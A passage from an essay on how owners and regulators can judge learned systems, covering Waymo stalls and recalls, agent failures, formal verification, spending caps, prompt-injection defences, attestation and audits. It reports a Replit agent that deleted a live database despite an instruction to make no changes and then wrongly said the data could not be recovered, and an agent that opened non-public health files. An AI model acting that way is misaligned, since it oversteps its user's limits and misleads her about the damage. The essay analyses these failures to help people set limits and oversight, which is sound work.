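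Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* refers to "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, a figure that appears to count stops rather than cars. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually continued by itself, but people had to retrieve at least 63 cars. At least three cars hindered the emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters' way at two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one caller waited 53 minutes.

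A rule that works for one car can fail for a fleet. Human Progress quotes Waymo's disclosure that about 70 remote workers are on duty at any time, for more than 3,000 cars. Suppose each worker can answer two questions a minute, or 140 in total. If the cars send 130 questions a minute, nobody waits long. If they send 170, the backlog grows by 30 every minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a question will wait more than two minutes.

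A tester who sent one car through a dark intersection 300 times would never discover this failure, because a remote worker would answer promptly each time. The rule of three assumes that one trial doesn't affect the next, but during the power cut every waiting car lengthened the wait for the others. In Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the stoppage an "operational management failure", as distinct from a fault in the cars' software. The distinction helps engineers decide what to fix, but anyone predicting what a car will do at a dark intersection has to count the remote workers as part of the system.

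Waymo knew the rule, the number of workers and the size of its fleet, so it could have estimated when the workers would fall behind. It said it had adopted the confirmation requests out of caution when it had few cars, and was now adapting them to its current fleet. Outsiders had much less information. Soon after the power cut, a commentary from Stanford CIS argued that Waymo should be "much more forthcoming" about such incidents. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that, at a conference with regulators on 9 January, the company would say only that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". Waymo first claimed that the number of stops was confidential, then released it on 30 January, 41 days after the power cut. At a city hearing in March, it still declined to say how long the disabled cars had blocked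 traffic.

### An update that changed how cars treat school buses

In Texas, as in most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, the company released software with a new way of predicting what other road users intend to do. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, a car running this software sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on because the software had incorrectly classified the car as being in the bus's way.

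| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the new software |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it broadly |
| 22 September | Waymo's monitoring picks up the first known case |
| October | Waymo's engineers find the cause, and NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all 3,067 affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall |
| 12 January 2026 | Another Waymo car passes a school bus in Austin |
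| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA announces an inquiry into whether the fix worked |

The feature that made the cars move on existed before the release. The engineers had changed a prediction it relied on, which changed the cars' behaviour in a situation that seems to have little to do with that prediction. A developer who retested only the part she had edited could easily miss such an effect. A regular passenger who had watched these cars wait properly behind school buses all spring would have had no reason to expect the change.

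Crash statistics would not have revealed the problem either. Waymo reports no collisions from this behaviour and 12 traffic citations. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), the fleet drives two million miles a week, so it covered roughly 18 million miles between mid-September and mid-November without a reported crash of this kind. The school district in Austin had documented 19 illegal passes, including one while a student was still in the road.

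The January case had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a car that stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Even a perfect correction to the August software would not have prevented this, because the mistake was the worker's.

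Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA is now examining happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) explains that Waymo also filed a recall in June 2026 because its cars could enter freeway construction zones at speed. In some cases, they did so because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The company resumed freeway trips that summer, but by November its cars had again driven into closed lanes and California had banned them from its freeways, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. A recall shows that a company believes it has found a fault, but someone still has to test whether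 the behaviour has stopped.

### Agents that deleted data and opened files

Software agents have failed in ways that would worry the user with the full backup drive. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose tools let people create software by describing what they want. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies.

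Lemkin noticed soon afterwards because he was working on the application every day. The agent told him the data could not be recovered, but he recovered it with Replit's restore function. The agent had been wrong about what it could safely do and about how to repair the damage. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to keep live databases separate from the ones the agent works on.

Lemkin had used the agent for days and had given it a clear instruction. But the instruction was only text for the model to read, and nothing in the software stopped the agent from deleting the database. Replit could have known this without running any tests, since it had built the connection between the agent and the live data. A customer could have found out by testing the same instruction in a copy of the application, though perhaps only after many attempts.

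Other failures leave no visible damage. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August. Unlike a deleted file, a file that an agent has opened looks the same as before, so someone has to check access records to find out that it was opened.

This exposes a gap in the trial with the spare drive. The user can find any deletions by checking her saved list of files, but the list won't show whether the agent read her medical letters while looking for space. To find that out, she would need to read a log that the agent can't alter.

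### The Boeing 737 MAX

An older kind of failure involves a rule that engineers could read but pilots could not. The Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017, had an automatic function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. MCAS was conventional software with conditions and actions written by engineers, so anyone with the specification could have worked out what a faulty sensor would do. It used only one of the plane's two sensors at a time, so a single false reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly.

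Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals with the agreement of the FAA, the US aviation regulator. The company assumed that if MCAS went wrong, pilots would recognise a familiar type of fault and deal with it within seconds. A US congressional committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had considered the outcome catastrophic. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful, but the FAA staff responsible for pilot training did not know this.

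In October 2018, a 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia and killed all 189 people on board. Boeing told airlines about MCAS less than two weeks later. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157.

Boeing had an accurate description of what MCAS would do and could have included it in the MAX pilots' manuals. A developer of a learned policy has no such description to give, but it can still know important facts that its users don't, and it can share them without understanding the neural network. For example, Waymo knew how long its cars would wait for an answer, and Replit knew what its agent could access.

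### How failures come to light

A single failure can show that a check was too narrow. For example, a test of hand signals would be too narrow if the officer always stayed in view. One failure can't show how often the system fails, because that also requires knowing how many times the system handled the same situation well.

For example, AutoSpies counts 11 incidents in which Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November 2026. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it provides over half a million trips a week. That is about one incident per quarter of a million trips, but most trips never go near a closed freeway lane, so this rate doesn't show how often the cars fail when they meet one. They failed more than half the time if they met 20 closed lanes in that period, but almost never if they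 met 20,000. The failure rate at emergency scenes can't be calculated from Morrison's letter either, since it doesn't give the number of scenes that driverless cars passed without trouble.

Reporting rules also determine which failures people hear about. California defines a "stoppage event" as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which a driverless car cannot proceed without outside help, so a car that blocks an ambulance for 110 seconds doesn't count. Waymo objects that the definition can also include harmless stops, because nobody can be certain without an expert's review that the car needed the help it received.

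Recalls depend partly on the manufacturer's own judgement. US law requires a company to report a defect once it decides in good faith that the defect affects safety, even if it has already fixed the problem. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* describes at least seven low-speed crashes into chains, gates and similar barriers between 2022 and 2024. Waymo had updated all the affected cars by the end of 2024, and the recall followed in May 2025, so anyone relying on recall notices would have learned of the fault only after it was fixed.

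Press attention also affects which failures become known. According to its letter to Waymo, NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation after a media report of one incident. A television station in Atlanta had broadcast video of a Waymo driving around a bus. The bus in the January case had cameras on its stop arms, which record passing vehicles. A district whose buses lack cameras would have fewer cases to report, even if the cars behaved just as badly. Waymo's cars are also white, with sensors on the roof and the company's name on the body, so bystanders can tell which company is responsible. A bystander who sees a private car block a fire engine usually can't tell whether a person or software was driving.

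Near misses are especially likely to go unrecorded. The day before the Indonesian crash, another crew had the same fault on the same plane and landed safely, but their report left out much of what had happened. Similarly, a user may never record a failure when an agent deletes a file she didn't need. So the public record probably includes too few failures overall, and too large a share of those are dramatic. A user cannot correct for this by counting news stories, and a product with no known incidents may have few customers or poor monitoring.

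### When a known failure rate may be acceptable

Defenders of these systems reply that people fail too, and that a system with a known failure rate may be worth using if the alternative is worse. The January school-bus case supports them, since five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, four of them while the Waymo was standing still. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on a recall. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, so withdrawing them until they never failed at an emergency scene could mean more injuries elsewhere.

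This is a good argument where someone has measured both rates, and it is why a list of failures is not by itself a reason to reject a system. But the comparison has to cover the harm being judged. Waymo's injury-crash rate doesn't include harm caused by an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late, and nobody has published a comparable figure for how often human drivers delay ambulances.

Failures that happen together can also be worse than the same number spread out. Human drivers make their mistakes separately, but one software release reaches thousands of cars, and one power cut can leave hundreds of them waiting for the same few workers. A city can cope with one stalled car on each of 60 days more easily than with 60 during a blackout, when its firefighters are already busy, but an annual average would treat the two as equal.

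A decision can be bad even when regulators have calculated the risk. In December 2018, after the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix MCAS. Grounding the planes would have been much safer, but the agency let them keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came about three months later.

The user's alternative to the agent is to manage the backup drive herself. If she deletes the wrong file once in 1,000 tasks and the agent does so once in 10,000, she is better off using the agent, provided its mistakes are no more serious than hers. But they could be more serious, because she might accidentally delete one video, while the agent could delete a whole year of them before she notices.

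## What can be proved or enforced without understanding the whole system

An agent cannot delete videos from a drive that blocks all deletions, and its user can know this without knowing how the agent makes decisions. Such limits are enforced outside the model. Engineers can also prove some facts about the model itself by treating its weights as one long calculation and working out which results are possible. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works for every program, but it doesn't rule out either of these approaches.

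### Proving a property of a very small network

Formal verification of a neural network starts with a property, which consists of a set of inputs and a condition that the output must meet for all of them. A program called a solver then searches the set for an input whose output breaks the condition. It returns such an input as a counterexample, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

Suppose a toy braking network receives one number, the distance *x* to an obstacle in metres. It has two hidden nodes of a common type called ReLU, which passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero:

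*a* = max(0, *x*)

*b* = max(0, *x* − 10)

braking = 20 − *a* + *b*

The property is that the car brakes with a force of at least 10, half its full force of 20, for every obstacle between 0 and 20 metres away. In tests at 5, 10 and 15 metres, the braking force is 15, 10 and 10. These results are encouraging, but they don't prove that the property holds at the distances in between.

A solver can begin with rough bounds. Over this range, *a* is between 0 and 20 and *b* is between 0 and 10, so braking cannot fall below 20 − 20 + 0 = 0. This bound is too weak to prove the property, because it combines *a* = 20, which happens only at 20 metres, with *b* = 0, which happens only up to 10 metres. The solver therefore splits the problem in two:

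- Up to 10 metres, *b* is 0 and *a* is at most 10, so braking is at least 10.
- From 10 to 20 metres, *b* is *x* − 10, so braking is 20 − *x* + *x* − 10, which is always 10.

Together these cases cover every distance in the range, so the property holds. If the property had required braking of at least 12, the solver would have returned a counterexample such as 15 metres. The proof applies only to these weights. If retraining changed the 10 inside *b* to 11, braking at 15 metres would drop to 9 and the property would no longer hold.

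Splitting makes verification slow. Every node that could be either on or off within the range can double the number of cases, so *n* such nodes can produce 2^*n* cases. For 300 nodes, that number has 91 digits. Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast for all of them as they grow.

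### From aircraft advice to camera images

Katz and colleagues tested their solver, also called Reluplex, on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid other aircraft. Engineers had replaced a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 small networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLU nodes. It received five numbers describing the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft, and scored five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out bad advice in situations that were not simulated.

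Reluplex avoids most of the splitting. It lets some nodes temporarily hold values that break the ReLU rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits a node only after repairing it five times. After it had split about 10% of the nodes, the bounds often made it unnecessary to split the rest.

The solver proved that none of the 42 networks tested would report "clear of conflict" in certain situations with an intruder directly ahead. For a property about distant, slower intruders, it found proofs for 41 networks in about 110 hours of computing and timed out on four. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is far away, and the solver found counterexamples in 35 networks. The counterexamples were valid, but the property was stricter than necessary. The researchers later learned that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks were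 strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice.

Solvers have improved a great deal since then. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools settled all 186 of the competition's ACAS Xu questions, with a limit of about two minutes each. The table shows how the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, did on several kinds of network.

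| Network | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 parameters | 139 properties proved and 47 disproved, out of 186 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million parameters | 18 proved, out of 18 |
| Simplified object detector | Images of 52 × 52 pixels | 66 proved, out of 72 |
| Two small vision transformers | Under 80,000 parameters each | 123 proved, out of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | None proved and 36 disproved, out of 45 |

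The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain more kinds of calculation that are hard to bound, and the organisers' transformer set also left out the easiest questions. The range of inputs also matters. Most of the image questions test whether the network's answer stays the same when pixels change slightly. A proof that faint noise cannot stop the network from detecting a child in one photograph would not show that it recognises the same child in a reflective jacket. A single frame from one of Tesla's cameras has about 1,850 times as many pixels as the object detector's images.

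Solvers also contain bugs. The organisers marked 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. Another tool, ACT, claimed to have proved all 200 transformer properties, far more than the winner. Nobody refuted these claims, but nearly all the questions with known counterexamples had been removed, so the set was a poor test of whether a tool "proves" false statements. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. Rounding can also affect the result. In a set of 50 questions about a cruise-control network, α,β-CROWN settled all 50 and disproved 16, while two other tools disproved 17. At least one question therefore received opposite answers, and both answers earned full marks under a rule that tolerates tiny numerical differences. Ladner and colleagues hope that solvers will eventually have to produce proofs that a separate program can check, so that users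 need not trust the solver.

Language models are much harder to verify. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, keeps predicting the same next word when the numbers representing its input change very slightly. The method certified 40% of the samples for changes within a radius of 0.002. A less cautious setting had certified 54%, but tests showed that some of those certificates were wrong, so the researchers increased a safety multiplier until the tests found no more errors. This is good evidence that the method works, but it is weaker than a mathematical proof. The certificates also cover only a single next word, so they don't show whether an agent built on a far larger model will delete a file 30 steps later.

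### Writing down what a pedestrian is

For ACAS Xu, an engineer can express "an intruder directly ahead" as a range of distances and angles. But nobody can write down the set of all camera images that contain a pedestrian, so nobody can state "the car brakes for every pedestrian" in a form that a solver could check.

One workaround is to have a second network draw the images. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a generator receives a distance and four numbers that vary the scene, then draws a vehicle at that distance ahead. The solver checks whether another network estimates the distance correctly for every image the generator can produce from a small range of these five numbers. The best tools settled 20 of the 21 questions. However, such a proof covers only images that the generator can draw, so it doesn't apply to fog if the generator never draws fog.

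The same difficulty affects software agents. "Delete no file" is easy to define, but "delete no file the user would miss" depends on what the user values. A property written in terms of file names and dates cannot capture the fact that a folder called "temp" holds the only scan of a house deed.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) propose that developers combine a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification. The proof may show that harm is impossible or put an upper limit on its probability, but only within the world model. They argue that society already demands high safety standards for critical infrastructure, and that AI systems that become equally dangerous should meet standards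 at least as strict. Developers would have to supply the evidence of safety for systems above certain levels of risk or capability.

An explicit world model has an advantage over a learned policy because outsiders can examine its assumptions one by one. For example, an engineer could point out that a model of a backup system assumes every deleted file stays in a bin for 30 days, when one storage service deletes files immediately.

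Critics doubt that anyone can write an adequate world model for the cases that matter most. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs about physical systems apply only to rough approximations of them, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions of a complex situation precisely enough. A proof that an agent's messages never cause serious harm would need a model of how people respond to them. This objection is strong against guarantees for a general-purpose assistant but much weaker for narrow systems. Engineers already rely on approximate models of brakes and aircraft, and a proof about a narrow system can at least limit the remaining doubt to its written assumptions.

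### A safe distance whatever the network decides

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who all worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, developed one such narrow guarantee in detail. Their 2017 paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which aims to guarantee that a self-driving car never causes a crash. They accepted that no car can guarantee it will never be in one, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from hitting it.

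Its simplest rule is not to hit the car in front. The minimum safe distance is

*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*Aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *ρA*)² / (2*B*) − *v*_f² / (2*F*)

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*ᵣ and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. *A* is the most it might accelerate before responding, *B* is the least it will then brake, and *F* is the most the front car might brake. The first three terms give the distance that the rear car needs to stop in the worst case, and the last term is the distance that the front car covers while stopping.

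Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, and *A*, *B* and *F* are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. Then

*d* = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 metres

or a gap of about two seconds.

The proof of the guarantee covers the whole journey. The car starts with a safe gap. If the gap ever falls below *d*, the car must respond within *ρ* and then brake at a rate of at least *B* until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula ensures that the car does not hit the one in front in the meantime. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked version of the proof for cars in a single line, and a method for turning the proven rule into program code without losing the guarantee. RSS does not depend on how the rest of the car works. A learned policy could choose the speed as long as the gap was safe, and a short piece of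 readable code could override it when the gap was not.

The proof depends on its assumptions about braking. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres instead of 25, and the gap may be 5 metres too short. A manufacturer could assume stronger braking, but in the extreme case it would have to assume that every car ahead could stop instantly, which would increase the gap in the example to 65 metres. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) defends a reasonable limit by arguing that human drivers don't expect the car ahead to brake like a race car either. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values because the values determine how much risk everyone on the road accepts.

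The rear car may also brake less well than expected. If a wet patch halves *B* to 2, the safe gap in the example rises to 95 metres, and a car that discovers the patch while braking cannot gain the extra distance. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined such changes in road and weather and concluded that safety cannot be guaranteed in some situations. They suggest dividing the operating domain into many small ones, each with its own values. The proof then holds within each domain, provided the car correctly recognises which one it is in.

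They also extended the formula to cover collisions that happen partway through braking. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second is following a loaded lorry travelling at 10 metres per second. The car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, but the lorry can brake at only 2. Ignoring response time, the car needs 56.25 metres to stop and the lorry needs 25, so the original formula gives a safe gap of 31.25 metres. But the gap shrinks by 33.3 metres before the car has slowed to the lorry's speed, so a car that starts 32 metres behind will hit the lorry while both are still moving. The original proof excludes this case by assuming that the front car can brake harder than the rear car.

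The formula also assumes that the car perceives distances and speeds correctly. If the car in front is travelling at 15 metres per second and the sensors measure 20, the calculated gap is 11 metres too short. If the network fails to detect a child in reflective clothing, as five of the six cars in ADAC's test did, there is no distance to put into the formula.

In a simulation described in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), a car braked hard for a pedestrian but still hit them, even though its response counted as proper under RSS at every moment. RSS also requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. In the tunnel, swerving would cause another accident, so this rule doesn't require the car to swerve. The rule to take care where visibility is limited is more useful there, because it might have made the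 car approach slowly enough to stop.

An owner can count the seconds between his car and the one ahead, but he can't tell from this whether the car enforces a minimum gap or merely tends to keep one. He has to learn that from the manufacturer or from someone with access to the code.

### Permissions, caps, copies and approvals

The agent's user is better placed because she can set many of the limits herself. Suppose she gives the agent a prepaid card with a total spending limit of $50. Before each payment, the card company adds the price to the amount already spent and refuses the payment if the sum exceeds $50. The total starts at zero and no accepted payment can take it above $50, so it stays within the limit whatever the agent decides. This argument has the same form as the RSS proof but requires far fewer assumptions about the world.

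The user can therefore check that the agent cannot pay more than $50. She can load a card with $5, try to buy something for $6, and see whether the card company refuses. She doesn't have to imagine the situations in which the agent might overspend, because the limit works the same way in all of them. To check that the agent will spend wisely, she would have to define wise spending and predict the agent's choices in every shop it might visit. Even with the cap, the agent could waste the entire $50.

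She still has to check the exact terms of the limit. A limit of $50 *per payment* allows ten payments of $50. A limit on one card doesn't apply to another card saved in her browser, and some companies allow a final charge to exceed the amount first approved.

The main limits for agents work in a similar way:

| Limit | What it guarantees, if it works | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only permission | The agent cannot change or delete the files | Read them and, if it is online, send them elsewhere |
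| Spending cap | Total spending stays below the cap | Spend all of it badly |
| Isolated copy | The originals stay intact | Misuse private information in the copy |
| Required approval | The action waits until the user agrees | Ask for approval of something harmful |

Permissions work best when they match the task closely. A backup agent has to write to the drive, but on many systems permission to write includes permission to overwrite or delete. The user could choose storage that keeps every old version of a file for 30 days and doesn't let the agent shorten that period. If the agent then deleted a file by mistake, she could restore it in a few minutes, provided she noticed within the 30 days.

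An agent can attempt the whole job on an isolated copy before anything real changes. For example, it might reorganise a copy of the user's folders. Ordinary software then lists every difference, and the user decides which changes to keep. Isolation prevents outside effects only if the copy has no connection to the user's accounts and the software that separates them has no security flaws.

How well approvals work depends on the user, who will probably start agreeing without reading if the agent asks 60 times a day. The request should come from the software that carries out the action and list the exact files affected. If the agent writes the request, it might ask "Remove duplicates?" when the action would delete a year of videos.

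The limit has to operate outside the model. A database that rejected the password of Replit's agent would have protected Jason Lemkin's data even if the agent had completely misunderstood his instructions.

All of these limits can prevent useful work as well as harm. The agent can't finish the backup with a full drive, no permission to delete and no money. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of loss in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, which presents CaMeL, a system that protects agents from instructions that attackers hide in mail or web pages. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another processes the untrusted text but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks it against written rules before every action. If a message contains "send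 the invoices to this address", the text cannot add that step to the program.

On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, an agent with these protections completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected one. That reduction seems acceptable for an agent that can make payments. But the guarantee covers only what the written rules forbid, so a badly chosen rule could still let a harmful payment through. It also doesn't stop the agent from making a poor plan from an honest request.

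### Checking that the running model is the assessed one

A spending cap still works when the model changes, because it does not depend on the model. Proofs about a network and test results apply only to the model that was assessed, as changing a single weight in the toy braking network showed. A user who relies on them needs to know whether she is using that model.

The easiest method is to compare outputs. The user sends the same requests many times to both the service and a trusted copy of the assessed model, then tests whether the answers follow the same distribution. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested 31 services from companies that offered Meta's openly published Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's original weights. Compressing the model to save money could cause such a difference.

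A large difference between the assessed agent and its replacement takes relatively few trials to detect. If the assessed agent asks about a full drive in 97% of trials and its replacement asks in 90%, about 80 trials give a good chance of noticing. If the replacement asks in 96%, it takes about 2,000. The test will not detect a change that affects only situations it leaves out. Most users of commercial agents also have no trusted copy of the assessed agent, so they can only compare today's answers with ones they saved earlier. A provider could also recognise the test requests and send them to the old model.

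Hardware attestation lets a user check which software a server is running. When the server starts, a protected part of its processor calculates a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes. If the hash also covers the model's weights, it identifies the model. The processor signs the hash with a secret key from its manufacturer, and the user's device compares the hash with the one an auditor published for the assessed version. Apple uses attestation for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some AI requests from its phones. A phone sends data only to servers whose software appears in a public log.

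*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) found that running the graphics processor in its protected mode slowed most typical language-model requests by less than 7%. But the user has to trust the chip's manufacturer and anyone with physical access to the machine. In 2025, academic researchers extracted signing keys from current server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Users of most agents also have no way to request an attestation.

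Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust the hardware. The provider publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights, called a commitment, and attaches to each answer a proof that those weights produced it. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the user can check it without learning the weights. *NanoZK* (2026) constructs such proofs one layer at a time. Checking a 12-layer model with layers up to 256 numbers wide took 41 seconds, or 4 seconds with 12 processor threads. For layers 768 numbers wide, the width of GPT-2, the projected time is about 6 minutes, or 30 seconds with 12 threads.

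These projections grow roughly with the square of the width. If that continued for Llama-3.1-405B, which has 126 layers, each 16,384 numbers wide, checking the proof on a single thread would take about 20 days. The provider also has to create the proof, which normally takes far more computation than running the model. Cryptographic proofs of the whole model are therefore impractical for the agents people use today, although a better method could change this quickly.

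| Method | What the user has to trust | Cost | Present reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing outputs | Her reference copy, and that the provider doesn't treat tests differently | Dozens to thousands of requests | Any model she can query, but best for those with published weights |
| Hardware attestation | The chip's manufacturer and the machine's physical security | Usually a slowdown of a few per cent | Large models, where the provider offers it |
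| Cryptographic proof | The mathematics and the software that checks it | Seconds to minutes of checking for small models, plus the cost of making the proof | Models around the size of GPT-2 |

All three methods identify a model, but an agent's behaviour also depends on its standing instructions, memory and tools. An attestation can cover instructions and software on the same protected server as the model, but not a storage service that another company runs or the contents of the user's own drive.

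## Relying on independent auditors and regulators

Owners cannot check most of what can go wrong with a learned policy, so they have to rely on someone with more access, such as an authority that approves cars, a certification company, or a laboratory that tests language models. They then need to know what the auditor was able to find out and whether those findings still apply to the system they are using.

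A pass is only as informative as the auditor's ability to find faults. Suppose one new release in ten has a serious flaw, and an auditor catches 80% of such flaws and never rejects a sound release. After a pass, the chance that the release is flawed is

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%

If 10% of releases are flawed, a pass from an auditor who catches only 20% of flawed releases lowers the chance that a release is flawed to 8.2%. A pass from an auditor who catches 80% lowers it to about 2%, but the two certificates may look the same. If a developer can secretly hire three of the better auditors and publish any pass, a flawed release has a 49% chance of getting at least one, assuming the auditors make their mistakes independently. The chance that a release with a published pass is flawed then rises to about 5%.

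Buyers can rarely learn an auditor's detection rate, but they can ask what evidence the auditor could examine. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. With direct access to the car's recordings, a regulator would not have had to depend on Cruise's account of them.

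An auditor's independence depends on who chose it, who pays it, and whether it can publish a bad result without the developer's consent. An audit can still have value if the developer pays for it. Companies also pay the accountants who audit their books, but those accountants answer to rules and regulators of their own.

Users can easily overlook what an audit covers. Many software companies advertise a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant assesses controls such as who can access customers' data. An agent's developer could receive a report with no exceptions even if the agent deleted files whenever a drive was full. Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, also cover the organisation's processes. They are some evidence that a developer works carefully, but they don't cover any particular action by its agent.

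### Claims, arguments and evidence

Regulators of cars increasingly ask for a safety case, which sets out a claim, the argument for it, and the evidence behind each step. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), from a British-based body that writes guidelines for vehicle software, treats personal transport as a service and covers development, manufacturing, operation, maintenance and decommissioning. A case for one small part of driving might look like this:

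- **Claim:** on approved motorways, in dry weather and at up to 60 km/h, the car stops before it hits a person standing in its lane.
- **Argument:** the car needs 36 metres to stop and detects people at least 60 metres away. It does not drive itself in rain.
- **Evidence:** brake measurements, 300 track runs in which the car detected a dummy in time, and tests of the rain sensor.

The stopping distance assumes a response time of half a second and braking at 5 metres per second squared, which gives 8.3 + 27.8 ≈ 36 metres. If a wet road halves the deceleration, the distance rises to 64 metres and the car hits the person. The argument therefore depends on the rain sensor, and an assessor should ask what happens on a dry day when a burst pipe has flooded one lane.

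The 300 runs put the failure rate for detection below about 1%, but only for dummies like those on the track. If the dummies all wore dark clothes, the evidence doesn't support a claim about every person, as ADAC's test with the child in reflective clothing showed. The claim also doesn't cover a child who runs out 20 metres ahead. A reader can find these gaps in the case without understanding the network, which is the main advantage of writing the argument down.

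The main objection is that a company can write a safety case to confirm a conclusion it has already reached. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice supporting evidence. She recommended that engineers instead look for ways it could be unsafe.

The best-known example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger. Those involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. An independent adviser, QinetiQ, had signed off the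 safety case when it should not have.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and to call them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would concentrate on what could go wrong. A regulator could go further and have a second team write the case against release. In the example above, that team would look for clothing, weather and road conditions that make the car fail to detect a person, and the company would have to answer each one with evidence.

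### What the UN rules require of self-driving cars

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum that sets technical rules for vehicles adopted the first global regulations for cars that do all the driving themselves, UN News reports in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulations do not cover driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's FSD (Supervised).

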